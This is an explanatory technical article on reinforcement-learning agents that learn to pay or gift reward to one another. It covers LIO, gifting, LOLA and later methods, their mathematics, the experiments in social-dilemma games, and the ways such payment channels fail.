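# Learned Reward Payments Between Reinforcement-Learning Agents and How They Are Exploited

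## What it means for one learning agent to pay another

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent takes, its environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make behaviour with larger rewards more likely. When several agents learn in the same environment, a designer can let one agent add to another's reward. This addition is a payment. An incentive channel is any rule or mechanism through which one agent's choices change another's reward. Designers build these channels because agents that each pursue their own reward often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off, and a payment can make better behaviour worth learning. The channels also give agents a new way to gain at others' expense.

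### How one agent learns

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. In most current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters, written $\theta$. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode (one run of the task), with later rewards counting for less:

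$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, records its actions and rewards, and then takes a step of size $\beta$ (the learning rate):

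$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action $a_t$ becomes more probable in situation $s_t$. The size of the return $G_t$ sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether the action becomes more or less probable. Most implementations first subtract a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of the expected return, so that an action becomes more probable when it turned out better than expected. Every incentive channel relies on this update being independent of the reward's source. An agent makes the same adjustment whether it receives 2 points from the environment or from a neighbour.

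### Several agents, and a payment between them

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which each agent sees only part of the state. It calls the reward from the environment extrinsic reward. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. Because the other agents are learning too, a policy that worked well early in training may do badly later, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

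Payments add a term to the reward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, the paper that introduced the method known as LIO, write the total reward of a recipient $j$ as

$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t)$$

The first part is $j$'s extrinsic reward, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The second part is the sum of the payments $j$ receives from every other agent $i$. Each giver's incentive function, with parameters $\eta^i$, computes the payment from the giver's observation, $o^i_t$, and the other agents' actions, $a^{-i}_t$.

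Paying another agent differs from an action like moving left because a payment influences the recipient through training. In one of the games that Yang and colleagues use, all agents commit to their actions and disclose them, the givers then compute payments, and everyone receives extrinsic reward plus payments. The payment therefore arrives too late to influence the action that earned it. It enters the recipient's return and makes that action somewhat more likely after the next update. One update does little (the recipients' learning rate in that game is 0.0001), so the recipient's behaviour changes visibly only after many episodes.

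A payment changes the objective that the recipient learns to pursue, whereas an ordinary action changes the state of the environment. An ordinary action can affect the agent's own return within the same episode, so the policy gradient can credit the action for that effect. If paying reduces the giver's reward and the giver learns by the ordinary policy gradient, the episode in which it pays includes that loss but usually none of the benefit, because the recipient has yet to learn from the payment. A recipient whose policy takes past payments as an input could in principle respond within the episode, but it would first have to learn that response, so the benefit would still be delayed.

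### The social dilemma

Payments matter most in a social dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give it with the same payoffs that Yang and colleagues use. The first number in each cell goes to agent 1:

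| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Agent 1 gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 0 instead of −1, a gain Altmann and colleagues call greed. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −2 instead of −3, a gain they call fear. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and get −2 each, although they could have got −1 each by cooperating. In the repeated game, the agents cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other, because that gives each agent −3 over two rounds, while mutual cooperation gives each −2.

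The arithmetic of a payment is short here. Suppose the giver pays $\eta_C$ when the recipient cooperates and $\eta_D$ when it defects. Yang and colleagues derive the recipient's update exactly. If $\theta$ is its probability of cooperating, then

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$$

Without payments the bracket equals −1, so every update makes the recipient more likely to defect. Once the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1, every update makes the recipient more likely to cooperate.

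Suppose a giver keeps defecting but pays the recipient 1.1 from its own reward for cooperating, and nothing for defecting. The recipient now gets −3 + 1.1 = −1.9 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The giver gets 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. Both agents do better than the −2 they had before, but the giver gets nine tenths of the gain, and their combined reward is −3, where mutual cooperation would have given them −2. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) reaches a similar outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, where mutual defection gives each player 1/3. Its agents are no-regret learners, which means that in the long run each does at least as well as its best single fixed action in hindsight. One player defects, pays the other slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, and keeps nearly 5/3. The recipient ends up with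 barely more than it had before. The split is very uneven, but it isn't exploitation, in which an agent ends up with less, counting payments, than it would have had if payments weren't possible.

In longer games, cooperation is a whole policy rather than a single move, so Hughes and colleagues sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compare average payoffs for each possible number of cooperators. Their definition requires that mutual cooperation yield more than either mutual defection or being exploited, and that at least one of fear and greed be present. Both are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so this definition is broader. It also includes Stag Hunt, where defecting is better only if the other player defects.

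### Three games that recur in the experiments

Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues designed, has $N$ agents and three places: a start, a lever and a door. The door opens only if at least $M$ agents are at the lever, with $M$ smaller than $N$. An agent receives 0 for staying put and −1 for going to the lever or for making any other move while too few agents are there. An agent that goes to the door while it is open receives +10 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after five steps. With two agents and $M = 1$, the best possible total is 9: +10 for the agent that leaves and −1 for the one that pulls the lever. Neither agent has an extrinsic reason to pull the lever, but a payment between 1 and 10 from the agent that leaves would give both a positive total reward.

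Cleanup is a public goods problem in which someone must give up reward to provide what everyone uses. Agents move on a grid with an apple field on one side and a body of water on the other, and picking an apple gives a reward of 1. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth of apples, which stops once the waste passes a threshold. The episode begins past that threshold, with no apples. Cleaning gives no reward and takes an agent away from the field, so each agent would rather pick apples while another cleans.

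In Harvest, each agent has an incentive to take too many apples. Apples are again worth 1 each, and they regrow faster where more uncollected apples are nearby. If agents strip a patch, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Restraint helps the group, but an agent that leaves an apple may lose it to a neighbour.

Different papers use the names "Cleanup" and "Harvest" for games with different rules, so their scores are seldom comparable. Hughes and colleagues run both grid games with five agents, each of which can fine the others with a beam. Yang and colleagues play Cleanup with two agents for 50 steps, on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares. Their agents see the whole map and have no beam for punishing each other. They also face a fixed direction, so an agent has to walk to the river to clean it. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*,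 put ten agents into Harvest and give them a beam that removes whoever it hits for 25 steps. All of these games are also very small compared with any market or computer network in which someone might want to deploy a payment channel.

### From side payments to peer rewards

Economists studied payments between players long before anyone trained agents to make them. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005) analyses games in which players, before play begins, make binding offers to pay one another depending on the strategies chosen. Even when everyone knows everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write, such offers do not always lead to an efficient outcome. Those players can reason about what a payment is worth, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns its worth by receiving it many times.

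Reinforcement learning researchers were late to let agents pay one another because they had carried over an assumption from the single-agent case: reward comes from the environment, and agents can only respond to it. Some researchers had already altered rewards, but with formulas the designer fixed in advance. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, reduce an agent's reward when it falls behind the others or pulls ahead of them. In 2020 Lupu and Precup dropped the assumption and let agents reward one another through an extra action they named gifting. LIO appeared the same year and made the payment a learned function, separate from the policy.

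### Training signal or money

The word "payment" covers two different things. In most of the experiments it is a training signal, a number that a program adds to another number before an update. Creating more of it costs nothing. Money, or anything else that agents' owners can spend, has to come from somewhere. Kolumbus and colleagues model payments of this second kind, and each agent's utility in a round is

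$$v_i = u_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (p_{ji} - p_{ij})$$

where $u_i$ is what the game itself yields and $p_{ij}$ is what $i$ pays $j$. Summed over all agents, the payments cancel. A payment that costs the giver exactly what the recipient gains is a balanced payment. If the giver bears less than the recipient gains, the payment is unbacked, and total reward grows although nothing in the environment has improved.

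Suppose the giver in the Prisoner's Dilemma above still pays 1.1 for cooperation, but at no cost to itself. When it defects and the recipient cooperates, the giver records 0 and the recipient −1.9, for a total of −1.9. Mutual cooperation totals −2. Adding up the rewards the agents learned from therefore ranks one-sided defection above mutual cooperation, even though its extrinsic total is worse, at −3 against −2. Counting only extrinsic reward corrects the ranking but leaves a question about fairness. In Escape Room, an agent that pulls the lever for a signal of 2 has a learned reward of +1 and an extrinsic reward of −1. If the two agents belong to different owners, the lever-puller's owner has lost a point and has nothing that could make up for it.

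A designer who owns every agent and cares only about their behaviour can reasonably use unbacked payments, creating as much reward signal as training needs. Problems arise when someone applies a result from that setting to one where the payer must fund the payment.

### Four ways a payment channel fails

Givers may stop paying, because when a payment has a cost, the giver's own updates tend to push the payment towards zero. In a group, each agent does best by taking what others give and giving nothing back. Recipients may also hold out for more. If an agent's help costs it 1 and is worth 10 to the giver, the agent can withhold that help until the giver offers more. In LIO, a recipient cannot refuse a payment, but it can still withhold the behaviour the payment was for.

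When payments are not deducted from the payer's own reward, they can draw agents away from the task. Lupu and Precup warn that agents with a large enough gift budget could ignore environmental reward altogether, since gifts are an easier source of return. The remaining failure is collusion, which harms a third party. Kolumbus and colleagues study auction bidders whose payments to one another lead to low bids, at the seller's expense. Because collusion can raise the payoff of every agent that pays or receives, checking those agents' rewards will not reveal it.

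## Training an agent to pay through a learned incentive function

In LIO, an agent's policy learns from both extrinsic reward and the payments the agent receives, while its incentive function learns to raise the agent's own extrinsic return. Payments can raise that return only by changing what the recipients learn, so training has to let the recipients update their policies before measuring the giver's extrinsic return.

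### One round of training

Yang and colleagues repeat five steps until training ends:

1. All agents play an episode with their current policies. This produces a trajectory, the record of states, actions and rewards.
2. At each time step, every giver's incentive function computes a payment for each other agent, and the program adds these payments to the recipients' extrinsic rewards.
3. Each recipient $j$ moves its policy parameters from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$ by an ordinary policy-gradient step on its total reward.
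4. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
5. Each giver $i$ adjusts its incentive parameters $\eta^i$ according to the extrinsic reward it earned in the second episode.

The design follows online cross-validation, an older technique that tunes one set of parameters by how well the system does on fresh data after another set has changed. The second episode doubles the experience each round needs, but reusing the first episode with a statistical correction worked less well. When Yang and colleagues tested that variant in a two-agent Escape Room where only one agent can pay, the giver earned less, its results varied more, and it paid more than it needed to.

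The incentive function is a neural network whose final layer limits each payment to between 0 and a fixed cap (3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in the other games), so the paying agent can reward other agents but cannot fine them.

In the fifth step, each giver maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t^{\,i,\text{env}}\Big]\;-\;\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\big\|r_{\eta^i}(o^i_t,a^{-i}_t)\big\|_1$$

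The first term is the giver's expected extrinsic return in the second episode, after the recipients have learned. It excludes the payments the giver receives, because the giver's policy update has already used them. The second term is the sum of the giver's payments in the first episode, multiplied by a cost weight $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 1$ a point paid counts as much as a point earned.

The cost appears only in this objective, so paying more doesn't reduce the reward that trains the giver's policy. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't bear the cost of payments it doesn't set. LIO's payments are therefore unbacked, and a builder whose agents must fund their payments would have to change this part of the design.

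### The gradient through the recipient's update

The giver's extrinsic return, written $J^i$ below, depends on the incentive parameters only through the recipients' updated policies. The chain rule splits that dependence into two factors for each recipient:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i=\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i$$

The first factor describes how recipient $j$'s new policy parameters would have differed if the payments had been slightly different. It comes directly from the recipient's learning rule:

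$$\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j=\beta\sum_t\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)\,\big(\nabla_{\eta^i}G^j_t\big)^{T}$$

Here $G^j_t$ is the recipient's return, which includes the payments. The second factor describes how the giver's return would change if recipient $j$ behaved slightly differently:

$$\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}\log\hat\pi^j(\hat a^j\mid\hat o^j)\;Q^{i,\hat\pi}(\hat s,\hat{\mathbf a})\big]$$

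This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines one agent's action probabilities with another agent's returns. $Q^{i,\hat\pi}$ is the extrinsic return the giver can expect after all agents take actions $\hat{\mathbf a}$ in state $\hat s$.

Multiplying the two factors gives a result that is easier to read:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i=\beta\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_t\Big[\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)\cdot\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i\Big]\;\nabla_{\eta^i}G^j_t$$

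The bracket is a single number for each action the recipient took. It is positive when making that action more likely would raise the giver's extrinsic return. The update increases the payments that followed the action if the number is positive and reduces them if it is negative. In two-player Escape Room, suppose the recipient happens to pull the lever in the first episode. In the second episode, the giver gets +10 whenever it is at the door while the recipient is at the lever. A higher probability of pulling the lever therefore raises the giver's return, so the bracket for that action is positive and the payment for it grows.

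This can happen only if the recipient sometimes pulls the lever, so Yang and colleagues make every agent choose some actions at random. The share of random actions falls from 50% to 10% over the first 1,000 episodes in the two-player game and stays at 30% or more in the three-player game.

An automatic-differentiation library can compute the whole gradient from a single loss, as long as the program keeps $\hat\theta^j$ as a function of the payments. If the program stores the updated policy as plain numbers, the dependence on $\eta^i$ is lost and the gradient is zero. The computation for one giver grows in proportion to the number of recipients. If every agent is also a giver, the number of giver–recipient pairs grows with the square of the group's size.

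### The proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients and memoryless policies converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of the proof is the rule by which the recipient updates its probability of cooperating, $\theta$. This probability rises when the payment for cooperating, $\eta_C$, exceeds the payment for defecting, $\eta_D$, by more than 1.

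It remains to show that the giver's updates produce such a gap. When the recipient switches from defecting to cooperating, the giver's extrinsic reward rises from −3 to −1 if the giver cooperates and from −2 to 0 if it defects. The gain is 2 in both cases. Payments that the giver receives cancel out, because they depend on the giver's own action. With $\kappa$ as the giver's learning rate, the updates are

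$$\eta_C\leftarrow\eta_C+\frac{2\kappa\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \eta_D\leftarrow\eta_D-\frac{2\kappa\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The gap grows by the same amount each round, so it eventually passes 1 and cooperation starts to rise. The same holds with the roles reversed, and both agents end up cooperating. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both learning rates at 0.001, as in the matching experiment, the gap grows by 0.04 a round and takes 25 rounds to go from 0 to 1.

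The algebra does not limit the payment for defecting or the probability of cooperating, $\theta$. The payment can fall below zero and become a fine, which the networks in the experiments cannot produce. During those 25 rounds, while the recipient is still learning to defect, the formula would lower $\theta$ by a total of 1.3, more than the whole range of a probability. If a program clipped $\theta$ at 0, small changes in the payments would no longer affect it and the giver's gradient would vanish. The experiments avoid this because their networks never assign an action a probability of exactly 0 and their agents keep exploring.

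A larger limitation is that the proof charges the giver nothing for paying. It contains no cost term, and in the matching experiment Yang and colleagues set the cost weight $\alpha$ to 0. Putting the cost into the same derivation makes the giver's gradient for $\eta_C$ proportional to

$$\frac{2\beta}{1-\gamma}-\alpha\theta$$

With the learning rate and discount factor above, the first part equals 0.2. When the giver is charged in full ($\alpha = 1$), the payment for cooperating grows only while the recipient cooperates less than a fifth of the time, and shrinks after that. If the recipient learns more slowly, at a rate of 0.0001, the threshold falls to one fiftieth. The objective subtracts the full payment but includes the benefit from only one small policy update, although that update may influence many later episodes. The proof therefore shows only that free payments lead to cooperation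 in this game, not that self-interested agents would pay for it.

No comparable proof covers games with changing states. In these games, each incentive function changes the rewards that the other agents learn from, and their learning changes the rewards the function should give. Yang and colleagues leave the analysis of this combined process open.

### What the giver must know about the recipients

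The basic version of LIO uses each recipient's actual policy parameters and gradients. These are easy to get when one designer trains all the agents in one program, but they are unlikely to be available when the agents have different owners.

The decentralised version, LIO-dec, replaces the real parameters with an estimate. After each episode the giver looks for the parameters that make the recipient's recorded actions most probable:

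$$\theta^j_{\text{estimate}}=\arg\max_{\theta^j}\sum_{(o^j_t,a^j_t)}\log\pi_{\theta^j}(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)$$

LIO-dec then runs a simulated policy update on this model, using the recipient's rewards and the payments, and differentiates through that update instead of the real one. It solved Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly than the basic version.

LIO-dec still requires the giver to observe or estimate the recipient's observations, actions and extrinsic reward, and to know that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that a giver would need these observations anyway to pay sensibly. A NeurIPS referee of their paper pointed out that "decentralised" often means that agents have no access to the global state or to each other's actions, and LIO uses both. In LIO, the word means that each agent has its own parameters and objective and that none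 can optimise the group's reward directly.

The fictitious update also has to resemble the real one. In these experiments all the agents run the same implementation, so the giver's model has the right form from the start. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) lists features of current training that make another agent's update hard to model, including optimisers that set a separate step size for each parameter, random replay of old experience, and exploration bonuses. The paper raises this problem for LOLA, an earlier method that also models the other agent's update, but a mismatch of this kind would distort LIO-dec's gradient in the same way.

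### Shaping others through actions

LIO belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent influences how others learn. The first widely used member was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built for games without payments. A LOLA agent maximises the return it expects after its opponent has taken one more learning step:

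$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\beta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

$V^1$ and $V^2$ are the two agents' expected returns. Besides the usual policy gradient, agent 1's update contains a term proportional to

$$\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^T\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

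The left part is the direction of change in the opponent's policy that would benefit agent 1. The right part measures how agent 1's behaviour alters what the opponent learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can make defection unprofitable by answering it with defection. Two LOLA agents with exact gradients learned to play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other.

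A LOLA agent can influence others only through its actions. In Escape Room, the giver should be at the door, but no action it takes there compensates the agent that pulls the lever. LIO separates the payment from the policy, so the giver can go to the door and pay the other agent for pulling the lever in the same time step. LOLA has the advantage in environments where no one can add a payment channel.

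LOLA and LIO also differ in their derivatives. In deriving LOLA, Foerster and colleagues ignored how $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ changes with agent 1's policy, although this term is generally not zero. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces failures of LOLA to its construction and presents a game in which LOLA agents can only converge to outcomes that are worse for both, because each pushes ahead, assuming the other will give way. The paper's remedy includes keeping the term that LOLA drops. In LIO the corresponding term is exactly zero, because a giver's incentive parameters do not enter its own extrinsic reward.

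The last difference is that a LOLA agent predicts its opponent's next update, while a LIO giver waits for the actual update and then plays another episode. Results from the variant of LIO without the second episode suggest that waiting accounts for some of LIO's stability.

### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma for 60,000 episodes of five rounds each and repeated the training 20 times. The agents observed the previous round's actions. Two LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation, with a joint reward near −2 per round, about as good as Foerster and colleagues had reported for LOLA. When an ordinary policy-gradient learner replaced one of them, the remaining LIO agent defected and the learner cooperated.

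Escape Room was the harder test, again with 20 runs per method. LIO reached a collective return near the maximum of 9 with two agents, and near the maximum of 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull the lever. Agents trained by ordinary policy gradient, which could not give each other rewards, stayed at the start or went straight to the closed door, and their collective return was negative.

The informative comparison is with agents that could pay but treated paying as one more action. One version could send a fixed reward of 2, and another could choose any amount up to the cap. Both solved the game in some runs and failed in others. LOLA agents with a reward-giving action were just as inconsistent. They found the cooperative solution in two of 20 runs in the version where only one agent can pay.

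Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the delay before a payment benefits the giver. Their explanation is supported by another baseline, in which the giver kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and then learned from its average reward in test episodes at the end. This giver learned to pay, but far more slowly than LIO and only with a very simple, fast-learning recipient. The comparison between LIO and the fixed-reward agents is less conclusive, because those agents' policies bore the full cost of each gift, whereas LIO's policy bore none. LIO's incentive function did learn from the cost, but at a tenth of the rate at which it learned from the benefit.

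The agents learned to direct payments to useful actions. Yang and colleagues grouped agents by what they did at the end of training and examined the payments each had received. Those that ended up at the lever had earned payments for pulling it and almost nothing for other moves. Payments to the agent that left by the door fell towards zero, because the lever-pullers gained nothing from them. A referee had objected that no experiment used more than three agents, and the published paper adds a five-agent game with three at the lever, in which LIO again reaches the best total.

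In Cleanup, with two agents and five runs per method, LIO collected more extrinsic reward than ordinary actor-critic agents (policy-gradient learners that also estimate returns), actor-critic agents with added reward-giving actions, and agents with Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion. On both maps, it came close to a centralised learner that optimised the joint reward directly. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

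This division of labour was not entirely stable. Around episode 30,000 on the smaller map, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while, and Yang and colleagues cite payments for the wrong actions as a cause. Later in training, the apple-picker's incentive function also began to reward scripted partners that fired the cleaning beam and missed, probably because its real partner no longer missed. An incentive function learns only from the behaviour it encounters, so once a recipient becomes reliable, the function may stop distinguishing good work from bad. Continued exploration prevented this in Escape Room, but it meant that the agents always made some deliberate mistakes.

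### What later methods changed

LIO accounts for a payment's effect on only one update of the recipient's policy, and the LIO paper suggested differentiating through several. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called MetaGrad, which also replaces the many givers with one central designer that pays every agent. The recipients make a chosen number of policy updates, and the designer then differentiates through all of them. MetaGrad also uses each round's second episode as the next round's first, which saves the extra experience LIO needs. The paper prefers a central designer for a practical reason, which is that LIO depends on some owners choosing to deploy LIO agents, and perhaps none would. MetaGrad reached the known best outcomes in the benchmark games, but its single designer pursues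 total welfare and so doesn't face the conflict of interest that makes payments between agents difficult.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues do not use derivatives of the recipient's learning rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) treats a long series of episodes, during which the other agents keep learning, as one large episode. The shaping agent's policy takes the whole history as input, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with rewards from later episodes as well as the current one. Other agents usually learn from a batch of $B$ parallel episodes, so one action shifts their update by only about $1/B$. To compensate, the method credits each action with later rewards averaged over the whole batch, then sums the gradients from the parallel episodes rather than taking the usual average.

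The shaping agent no longer needs its partners' parameters or learning rules, and its horizon is much longer than one update. It influences others through its actions, which could in principle include payments. However, training requires partners that repeatedly start learning from scratch. Zhou and colleagues criticize the same requirement in M-FOS, an earlier method of this type, as unrealistic when the other agents are partly adversaries. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, published in 2025, credits M-FOS with overcoming LOLA's short horizon but finds that its two-level design scales poorly.

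Another group of methods relies on a rule instead of modelling how the recipient learns. Zhou and colleagues train agents called Reciprocators, which have no payment channel. Each one keeps a running balance of how much another agent's actions have raised or lowered its expected return, minus its own effect on that agent. Its internal reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the other agent, so it is rewarded for helping agents that have helped it and harming agents that have harmed it. This reward arrives within the episode, which removes the delay. However, the designer has decided in advance that the agent should reciprocate, whereas a LIO giver pays only if paying raises its own return. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) stays closer to LOLA. It builds on a method that models the opponent as choosing actions according to their estimated value, and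 reduces shaping to a simple addition to the policy gradient.

Two papers keep payments and report better results than LIO. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduce LASE, in which each agent gives away part of its own reward, with larger shares going to agents whose actions it estimates have helped it. They criticise LIO because its payments are not deducted from the giver's reward, which changes the game being played, and because someone must set the scale of payments by hand. LASE achieved a clearly higher collective reward than LIO over five runs in each of four grid games, including Cleanup with four agents.

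Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, replaces the incentive function with a fixed rule for exchanging reward differences between neighbours. They ran each method 20 times, with 4,000 rounds of 10 episodes per run. With unchanged rewards, DRIVE and an older method that exchanges fixed tokens cooperated more than LIO in two- and four-agent versions of a coin-collecting game and in 12-agent Harvest. LIO did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs, but it cooperated less in most games once the scale of the rewards changed. DRIVE doesn't need to model how any agent learns, but it depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully.

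These results make LIO a weak default for a new system with more than a few agents, although the comparisons are biased toward the newer methods. In both papers, the researchers compared LIO with their own method in games they had chosen, and neither paper includes Escape Room, where LIO did best. The newer methods also solve a somewhat different problem. A LASE or DRIVE agent follows a sharing rule that its designer wrote, so the experiments show what happens when everyone adopts the rule, but not whether a self-interested agent would learn to adopt it.

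Economics has supplied the missing theory. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models the payer as a principal who offers contracts to a learning agent, and proves convergence to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. Because learned policies are only approximately optimal, an agent may be almost indifferent between complying and deviating, so the method adds a small extra payment to make complying more attractive. In experiments on social dilemmas, the contracts achieved high total welfare while changing the agents' rewards very little.

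## Giving reward as an ordinary action, and who funds the gift

LIO has to predict or observe how recipients learn. Gifting avoids this by adding "give reward" to each agent's list of actions and letting a standard learning algorithm learn when to use it. Lupu and Precup define a gift as a reward that reaches one agent as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action. The giver needs no model of the recipient and no second network, but nothing in the method helps it learn what gifts can achieve.

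### Three funding rules

Lupu and Precup compare three ways of funding gifts. Under zero-sum gifting, an agent can give as often as it likes, and a gift of size $g$ immediately lowers its own reward by $g$, so the payment is balanced. Under a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with an allowance that it can only give away, and giving does not change its own reward. Under a replenishable budget, the allowance starts at zero and grows by a fixed fraction of the extrinsic reward the agent collects. Gifts received do not add to it, which keeps agents from refilling each other's budgets. Both budget rules produce unbacked payments.

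With the settings that Lupu and Precup chose for their experiment with ten agents, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Cost to the giver | Limit on giving | Most that gifts can add to total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 per gift | None | Nothing |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 per agent per episode | 400 per episode |
| Replenishable budget | None | 1 for every 2 apples collected | Half the extrinsic reward |

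### What a standard learner finds out about giving

The agents in this experiment are deep Q-networks. Such a network estimates the return that will follow each action, written $Q(s,a)$, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

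$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\beta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

For a zero-sum gift, $r$ is $-g$. Unless the recipient reacts within the episode, the giver ends up in the same state as if it had stood still. The learned value of giving is therefore the value of standing still minus $g$, and a trained agent gives only when exploring. With a budget, the $-g$ disappears and giving is worth as much as standing still, but it still takes a turn the agent could have used to walk towards an apple. Neither calculation includes the change in the recipient's policy, which comes in later episodes.

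### The Harvest experiment

Lupu and Precup used Harvest, the game in which apples stop regrowing wherever agents have stripped a patch. Each agent had a tagging beam, which removes other agents for a while, and a gifting beam of the same range. A gift of 1 was split equally among all other agents in range, so three agents in range each got a third. Agents saw only a limited area in front of them and couldn't observe each other's actions or tell one agent from another. A fourth group played without gifting. Each curve in the results averages four sets of training settings.

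For the first 1,000 episodes, all four groups did about equally well. Then the group without gifting and both budget groups learned to pick apples faster than the apples could regrow. Their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, to the same depth and for the same length of time. Returns here include gifts, so the reward created by the budget groups' gifts could only have raised their scores, but it did not prevent the collapse. The zero-sum group's returns dipped briefly, and it reached its best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

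All the groups ended at about the same level, and in each one agents tagged each other until few enough remained active for the apples to last. Zero-sum gifting therefore changed the course of learning but not the final outcome. That is still useful when agents learn while doing real work, since a temporary collapse can do permanent damage.

Gifting fell towards zero under every rule. The budget groups still chose the gift action occasionally, but only to wait after their budgets had run out.

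### Whether the gifts worked as incentives

Lupu and Precup attribute much of the benefit to the penalty for giving. Agents began training with entirely random actions, so they often gave reward by chance. A zero-sum agent lost 1 reward each time it did this with another agent in range. It could prevent the loss by tagging any agent in front of it, so it learned early how far its beams reached. During the collapse, zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifting but kept fewer agents active, which means that a far larger share of their shots hit. When overharvesting began, they already knew how to tag and only had to do it more often.

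An agent under a budget rule gets no such feedback, because its reward is the same whether or not its gift reaches anyone. Lupu and Precup give this as the reason the budget groups did no better than the group without gifts.

Weaker evidence suggests that gifts also encouraged restraint. At equal numbers of active agents, the zero-sum group sometimes harvested more sustainably than the others, and a re-test with both beams switched off also supports this. But Lupu and Precup measured how often agents gave, not whether the gifts went to agents that had left apples unharvested. They could have separated the effect of receiving gifts from the effect of the penalty for giving by adding a group whose agents lost 1 reward for firing the beam with another agent in range, but delivered nothing. If that group had also avoided the collapse, the gifts would have been unnecessary.

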